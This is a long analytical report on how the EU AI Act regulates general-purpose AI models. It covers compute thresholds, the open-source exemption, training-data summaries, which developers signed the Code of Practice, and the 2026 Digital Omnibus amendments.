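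The model with 400 billion parameters from the first section took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. To cross the threshold, a company would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which means training it on about 5 trillion more tokens. A bank that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

Developers often keep their compute figures secret. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the 400-billion-parameter model, training on about 1.4 trillion tokens would reach the systemic-risk figure. The test is therefore stricter for a company that does not know the original figure, at least for the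 largest models.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model normally has duties only for its own changes. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the safety duties of Article 55. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its spokesperson said that companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

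That is reasonable for the bank, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, since a short fine-tune can remove a model's trained refusals. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee such changes in its own risk assessment. The developer can do this for a model on its own servers, where it can also block the user, but it cannot control what others do after an open release.

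A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, another company that builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU takes on the provider's duties. That company may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

### What counts as open source

The Act's exemption for open-source models without systemic risk also frees developers outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative. Companies use the term "open source" loosely, so the guidelines explain which models qualify.

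A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify as open-source, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models set such a user limit. A developer may still ask for credit or require others to share the model on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

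The developer may not charge for the model, even indirectly. It loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and makes users pay or watch advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data only for security. The developer may sell optional support. Its published information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations and explain how to build the model into a product.

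### The template for training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) followed two rounds of comments, which drew more than 430 responses and then 111. The template covers data used at every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question. The developer must publish the summary on its website by the time the model goes on the market. How much the developer must disclose depends on where the data came from.

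| Source of data | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave general or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of each large dataset, with a link if available | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | The rights holders and their works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | All other names |
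| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers, their behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains, pages and individual works |
| Users of its products | Whether it used their data, and from which products | The amount and details of the data |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the general-purpose models used, if they are on the market | Technical details of how it used them |

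A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. The developer gives the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range.

A novelist cannot tell from such a summary whether a company trained its model on her books. The summary may not list her website either, because a small site is unlikely to be in the top 10%. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but it will not check individual works.

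The Commission defends this by pointing to the word "summary" in the Act. Recital 107 also calls for a text that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and for the Commission to consider trade secrets. This is a good answer to writers who wanted every title listed, but it is less convincing for private datasets, because the recital gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a summary might list. Under the template, a developer can withhold the name of a large private database simply because it is not already public.

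### The summaries published so far

The main study of how developers use the template is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). They searched developers' websites, model repositories and technical reports in January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models by then. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

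The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They graded all five on 242 points, covering how clear and complete the information was (transparency) and how easily people could find, understand and use it (usefulness).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
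| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish-language project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information. The researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as the legally required summary.

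The scores depend on the researchers' weighting, and they mostly measure how well a developer completed the form. Bria scored highly partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. Still, the results show that the template is workable. If a public Swiss project and a volunteer-style collaboration can complete it, the largest companies can too. A better explanation for their silence in January is that nobody could fine them until August.

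### Did the Commission narrow the law?

The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP seems to cover slightly fewer small models than Recital 98 does. One of the eight models that the Commission used to set the threshold has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It seems to fit Recital 98 comfortably, but its training compute comes to only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

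The list of outputs leaves a more serious gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model that generates proteins and took 10^24 FLOP to train. That is ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but proteins are neither language nor images. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The Commission would have to justify that designation, whereas a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute is covered from the start as a general-purpose model.

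The one-third rule has the largest practical effect because it exempts almost every company that fine-tunes a model from the obligations for model providers. The Commission chose a very generous reading, but it did not remove a clear duty, since the Act itself set no such threshold.

The guidelines are strict on other points. Models released under several popular kinds of licence do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The guidelines also apply the Code's rule on reporting serious cybersecurity breaches to every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those that have not signed the Code.

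### What compute thresholds miss

The 10^25 threshold has drawn the most persistent criticism, because a developer can build a very capable model without reaching it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI at the time of use, cites four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers questions. The guidelines address much of this by counting the compute behind reused weights, but they do not cover distillation or compute at the time of use.

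In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count, although the small model has gained some of the larger model's abilities.

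A model can also use more compute at the time of use, by generating a long chain of reasoning before answering or by trying many answers and picking the best. This can let it solve harder problems without changing its parameters, so its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on this kind of compute, and that even the most detailed technical defence of the EU's thresholds treats it as an open problem. It is also hard to regulate through the developer, because a customer may decide how much compute to use for each answer.

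The Commission concedes in the guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but argues that it is the most suitable measure at present because even small companies can estimate it. The Commission says that it may use benchmarks in future. Under the law, a model's capabilities or a Commission decision can put it in the upper tier whatever its compute.

In principle, this covers distilled models. But under the guidelines, developers only have to notify the Commission when they cross a compute threshold, so the AI Office or the Scientific Panel would have to find distilled models below it themselves. The Commission has not prioritized preparing for this. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document from early 2026 "de-prioritized" the rules on criteria for designating models.

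### Pressure to raise the threshold

Governments, by contrast, complained that the threshold catches too many models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own developers, and that Yoshua Bengio, who had helped lead the drafting of the Code, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal for a threshold of 10^26 with regular reviews, which the Act allows but does not require.

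If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. That would reduce the AI Office's work, but it would also make it even easier for developers to stay below the threshold through distillation. The guidelines offer a more precise way to handle models that cross 10^25 FLOP without being exceptional. A developer can submit test results showing that its model lags behind the most advanced ones, a standard that the Commission expects to rise over time. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

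The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the 10^25 compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Both this threshold and the 10^23 test were unchanged at the end of July, days before enforcement began, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which lists no change to either among the amendments in the Digital Omnibus.

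## Which developers signed the Code and which refused

A company signs the Code by emailing a completed form to the AI Office, and it can commit to a single chapter rather than the whole document. On 1 August 2025, the day before developers' duties began, the Commission announced the first 26 signatories. Euronews reported that they included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral.

The list of signatories has changed since the European Commission (2025) first published it. The Commission listed 28 companies in April 2026 and had cut the list to 21 by September. Neither count includes xAI, which signed only one chapter.

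| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code by August 2025 and still listed in September 2026 | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed the whole Code later | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA (by April 2026), AI Studio Delta (by September 2026) |
| Listed in April 2026 but not in September | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
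| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, and all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba |

The Commission did not explain why the eight firms left its list. All were small and had no prominent model of their own, so their departure made little difference to the Code's reach. None of the large developers that signed in 2025 has left. Apple and Nvidia also train language models and are not on the list, but their absence has attracted much less attention than Meta's.

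### What a signature gives

Signing makes dealing with the regulator easier. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance", with enforcement focused on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that completes the standard documentation form knows in advance what officials want to see, while a company using its own format must first convince them that it contains the same information.

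The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Under Article 101 of the Act, it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signatories can also influence how the Code is interpreted. They have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the text consistently, and developers that refused to sign are not members. Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so members learn early how officials interpret these words and can argue for a different interpretation.

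Signing the Code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission can still decide that a signatory's tests were too weak or its risk limits too lenient for Article 55. The wiki article on the Code therefore overstates the Code's legal effect when it states that regulators will assume that companies following it meet the law's requirements.

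According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. By October 2026, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and even if it does, they are unlikely to arrive soon. It requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the first one, on quality management, came out in October 2026. At the same pace, a request made now would produce a first standard for general-purpose models in 2030.

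Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the EU warned that they might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

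The Code is therefore the standard even for companies that reject it. The AI Office's first formal requests, sent in August 2026, also suggest this. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects developers to have either signed or complied with the three chapters "another way". If he is right, a company that refuses to sign avoids a public promise but still has to explain itself in the Code's terms.

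### Why most leading developers signed

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it intended to sign the Code if the AI Board approved the existing text, a condition that protected it against late changes. In the same announcement, it launched a programme to sell and build AI in Europe and noted that EU countries were among its largest markets for subscribers. OpenAI has since advertised that it was the first American company to sign.

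Anthropic said it backed the Code because it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. It added that flexible safety standards could coexist with innovation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He particularly welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, which campaign groups had criticised during the drafting.

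Among European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the whole Code, which Aleph Alpha had helped draft. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* praised the Code's proportionality and its transparency towards firms that build on or modify a model. Aleph Alpha sells to governments and businesses that need to account for the software they use, so documentation is part of what it offers them.

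These reasons suggest that signing required fairly little extra work for most of them. Several large developers already had safety policies and testing teams, and a smaller developer with no model in the systemic-risk tier had to follow only the transparency and copyright chapters. In return, the signatories got a more predictable regulator and some good publicity.

Google signed with the most detailed reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier ones, but it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and use in Europe. The dangers it named were departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

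The chairs had already addressed much of Google's copyright objection by removing the checks on third-party datasets. Its objection about approvals is weaker, because a developer does not need the AI Office's consent to release a model, though the developer might delay a launch to finish its report. Google had a real concern about trade secrets, because the Office receives the reports unredacted. Google signed despite these objections and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate", which it can now do as a member of the Taskforce.

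### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. In a statement quoted by The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it said that it supported AI safety. It called other requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

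Signing only the safety chapter is a curious choice if xAI's aim was to avoid work, because that chapter is by far the most demanding of the three, while the Transparency chapter largely consists of a form. xAI must still document its models and have a copyright policy, because Article 53 requires both, and the Commission notes in its list that xAI has to demonstrate this through "alternative adequate means". By refusing the other two chapters, xAI avoided only their additional detail, such as the 14-day deadline for answering downstream companies and the rules on respecting opt-outs other than robots.txt.

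xAI's decision also shows a drawback of letting companies sign by chapter. The arrangement brought a developer of advanced models into the safety commitments, which is worth having, but it allowed that developer to leave authors and business customers with only the Act's vaguer protection.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported his reasons: the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also said Meta shared other businesses' concerns about overreach.

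He was partly right about the scope, since Article 55 does not mention a company-wide framework, outside evaluators or six-monthly reports. But the legislators wanted a code with specific measures because the article was so general, and a voluntary code binds only the companies that accept it.

His complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing. A signatory can follow the Code and still lose a case, since signing gives it no presumption of conformity. But a company that refuses has to interpret "adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art" testing without an agreed text to cite. The uncertainty comes mainly from the Act, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

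Meta probably had another motive, which Kaplan did not mention. In 2025 anyone could download its best-known models, the Llama series. Several of the Code's safeguards, such as monitoring use or withdrawing a model, are easy to apply on a developer's own servers but almost impossible once thousands of people have copies.

That explanation has since weakened, because Meta has changed how it releases its models. It kept the weights of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released version 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, although it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called version 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If it is that capable, publishing the weights would not reduce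 Meta's paperwork, since the open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Meta also said nothing about the weights of its next model, Muse Wonder, according to an October article, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

In July 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which helps companies meet the Act's labelling rules. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to that code, roughly half of them small and recent companies. Meta's objection to the model Code was therefore to its contents or timing rather than to voluntary codes in general.

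### The missing Chinese developers

By September 2026 no Chinese developer had signed the Code for general-purpose models or the content-marking code. The only Chinese-owned company named among the content-marking code's signatories was the computer maker Lenovo, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

Zhang Ying describes a dilemma for Chinese developers. Signing EU commitments to win European customers might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced model weights, while waiting means higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in how the rules develop. Zhang was writing about the marking code, but the dilemma would be more serious under the model Code, which has developers give detailed safety reports to a foreign regulator.

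European companies are using Chinese models even though the developers did not sign the Code. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Zhang also points to June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide. A company that has downloaded an open model to its own hardware does not face that risk. These companies seem to care more about price and control than about whether a developer has signed the Code.

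On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). These match the four risks that every signatory of the EU's safety chapter must assess, except that DeepSeek's policy omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

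Under its AI risk management policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones and places it in a tier for each risk, according to a Chinese report by Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
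| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's limit |

If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. This rule is sensible, and stricter than testing only the finished product. The committee that approves releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product development, so all of them work for the company unless it invites outsiders.

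Like the EU's Code, DeepSeek's policy includes risk tiers, a safety margin, comparison with a reference model and a published summary. Liu does not link the policy to the EU, and developers elsewhere use similar methods, so the resemblance does not prove EU influence. It does suggest that DeepSeek could now answer many of the AI Office's questions without signing. The Office would probably be concerned that DeepSeek's lowest tier depends on what rivals have already released, and so rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. The Office has discouraged signatories from using similar marginal-risk clauses.

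### The first year without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties but faced no penalties for ignoring them, and Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach as very cooperative. The year is therefore a fair test of what signing the Code achieves by itself.

Some developers' safety policies became more like the Code soon after it took effect. xAI published a new version of its risk management framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the first list of signatories appeared. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to assess.

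The Code may deserve only some of the credit for this. xAI had already published a draft in February, and companies revise these policies regularly. From January 2026, a California law also required the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, whether or not they had signed the Code. Google's addition is stronger evidence of the Code's influence because it matches a specific requirement, though Google may have had other reasons for it.

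The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the Code. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the large developers without a summary in January 2026 included signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta and xAI. Of the four good summaries in their study, three came from developers that are not on the list of signatories (the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Hugging Face), and the fourth came from Bria AI, which is a signatory.

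The sample is too small for a statistical comparison. But many of the largest signatories missed the one duty whose result anyone could check, which suggests that signing did not reflect a strong commitment to the law as a whole.

The most important evidence is in the frameworks and model reports that signatories send to the AI Office, which are mostly not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Office has seen great improvements in testing or security, or very few.

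OpenAI waited to explain publicly how its work on safety, security and transparency corresponds to the Code until the end of July 2026, as the grace period ended and enforcement approached (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Because the account is OpenAI's own, it is useful to a regulator mainly as a list of claims to check.

On this evidence, developers who signed mostly committed to what they were already doing or had planned. The Code filled some gaps in their policies and led them to send documents to Brussels, a real gain for a regulator that had received almost nothing before. There is little sign that it changed which models they released, or when. Larger changes came after the incidents of summer 2026. Liu reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November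 to January to allow more time for safeguards. Liu doesn't attribute either decision to the Code.

### Has refusal cost anything?

Meta has faced no visible consequences so far for refusing to sign the Code. It has kept releasing models, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU launch of its Muse AI agent (Kostaki, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency). The same day, the Commission was ready to accept Meta's commitments in a separate investigation under the Digital Services Act, so the two were evidently still able to work together.

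The disadvantages of refusing are less visible. Meta has to build its own case for compliance and takes no part in the Taskforce's discussions. If the Commission fines it under the model rules, it will have no commitments under the Code to cite as grounds for a lower fine. These disadvantages matter only if the AI Office examines Meta closely, and the Office is small and has to choose its cases.

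The Commission's most prominent questions have instead gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the full Code. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents because of what their models had done. Signing the Code did not exempt them from questioning.

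## The Digital Omnibus on AI: what was delayed and what was not

While developers were deciding whether to sign the Code, many European companies wanted the EU to postpone the Act itself. They partly succeeded in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (an "omnibus" is an EU law that amends several others at once). The amendments delay the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months but barely change the duties for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties still began on 2 August 2026.

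### The campaign for delay

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, supplied much of the argument. In a September 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, written at the Commission's request, he argued that heavy and overlapping rules were holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks. He was less worried about the rules for general-purpose models, because the Code and the guidelines had clarified developers' duties.

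On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, wrote to the Commission to request a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, whose duties were due to begin 30 days later. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. A week after the letter, the Commission published the Code, which Mistral then signed.

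The US government objected to EU digital rules in general. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told EU ministers that lower steel tariffs would depend on changes to the EU's digital rules.

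The most practical argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to comply without a standard to follow and, in some countries, without an authority to ask. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists delays in standards, compliance tools and the appointment of national authorities as the background to the proposal.

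This argument was much weaker for general-purpose models. Their developers had the Code, the guidelines and a template for the training summary, even if all three came late, and their regulator already existed. That probably explains why the EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for models. American pressure explains less, since the rules for models affected American companies most and the EU kept them.

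### The case against delay

In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's plans for digital law "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". In the European Parliament, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens urged the Commission not to use simplification to weaken protections.

They were concerned about the people whom high-risk systems judge. Companies use such systems to analyse CVs, mark school exams and assess loan applications, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) pointed out. The Act requires the makers of these systems to check the training data, test for accuracy and let a human oversee the results. If a faulty system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will not have those protections. Applicants had no part in the delays, which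 came from standards bodies, national governments and the Commission.

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) without an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But it could have compared, for example, a shorter delay or a delay only for the requirements that depend most on standards. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. That reasoning leaves out the people affected by those systems during the delay.

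The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small firms. It reported broad support for simpler rules and lower costs, with some disagreement on particular measures. It estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier had ruled out a pause. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Fazlioglu's analysis for the privacy association IAPP, concludes that the agreement made significant amendments but left the Act's overall structure intact. The negotiators had to hurry because many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August.

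The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

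| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
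| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market get until 2 February 2027 | Systems already on the market get until 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Companies must do their best to ensure that staff know enough about AI | The Commission and governments encourage companies to train staff | Companies must support staff in learning, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
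| New prohibitions | None of the banned practices specifically covered sexual deepfakes | None | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's authority over AI systems | Can supervise systems built on the same provider's model, but not exclusively | Exclusive authority, with the detailed powers left to a later act | Exclusive authority, with more exceptions and with detailed powers in the law itself |

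### The new dates for high-risk systems

Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk rules could have started before the final dates. If the Commission had declared in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules for hiring software would have applied from July 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the EU's data protection bodies, in an opinion on the proposal, warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan for, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready.

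The delay also increases the number of products exempt from the high-risk requirements. The Act does not apply these requirements to a system already on the market when they begin, unless the maker later changes its design significantly. According to recital 39, one unit sold before then is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Under the 2024 timetable, it would have had to launch the software before August 2026.

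Developers update software often, so many products will eventually lose this exemption. But a company now has a reason to release a system before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030.

Some changes reduce the rules themselves. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machine safety law by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also decide where existing laws on products such as medical devices and toys protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duties in the Act. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A program that only makes a machine more convenient to use is not a safety component unless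 its failure would endanger someone.

Providers can conclude that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but they must register it in a public database. The Commission proposed removing this registration requirement, and the Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal. Under the final law, providers have to submit less information, but outsiders can still see who is claiming the exemption.

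### Marking and the new ban

The 2024 Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to comply, partly so that a code of practice on marking could be ready first, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Lawmakers allowed four months. Systems released from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones have had to comply since 2 December.

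The ban on sexual deepfakes began on the same day. The Commission had not proposed it, but the subject became urgent in January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok had used it to undress people in photographs. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

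A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such material, such as a nudifier app. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system that predictably produces such material without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material.

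The second situation matters to developers of general-purpose models, many of whom also sell image generators. They must keep up with the state of the art and respond when people get around the safeguards, but they do not have to make misuse impossible. Lawmakers accepted that developers of open-source systems can do less to correct problems after release.

### What changed in the rules for models

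Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows only one amendment in the chapter on general-purpose models, to Article 56(6) on codes of practice.

Under the 2024 text, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amendment removes this power. Recital 41 explains that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

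The change makes little difference to companies that have signed the Code, but it removes one way of giving the Code firmer legal status while there are still no standards to replace it. The drafting is also slightly inconsistent, because Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code although the approval procedure no longer exists.

Lawmakers left the other model rules as they were in 2024, including the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the compute threshold and the August 2027 deadline for older models. They also kept Articles 88 to 94, which let the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks.

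The Omnibus also keeps 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine model providers. Article 113 applies the model duties from 2 August 2025 but excludes Article 101, which contains the power to fine, so Article 101 follows the Act's general start date. The companies that signed the July 2025 letter got most of the changes they wanted for high-risk systems, but none for models.

The Omnibus also gave model developers a new duty. Article 25 already required suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information, technical access and other help they would provide. The amended article names AI models among those components. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A supplier that breaks the rule can now face a fine. Because this duty is part of the high-risk rules, it begins only in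 December 2027.

### The AI Office's authority over products

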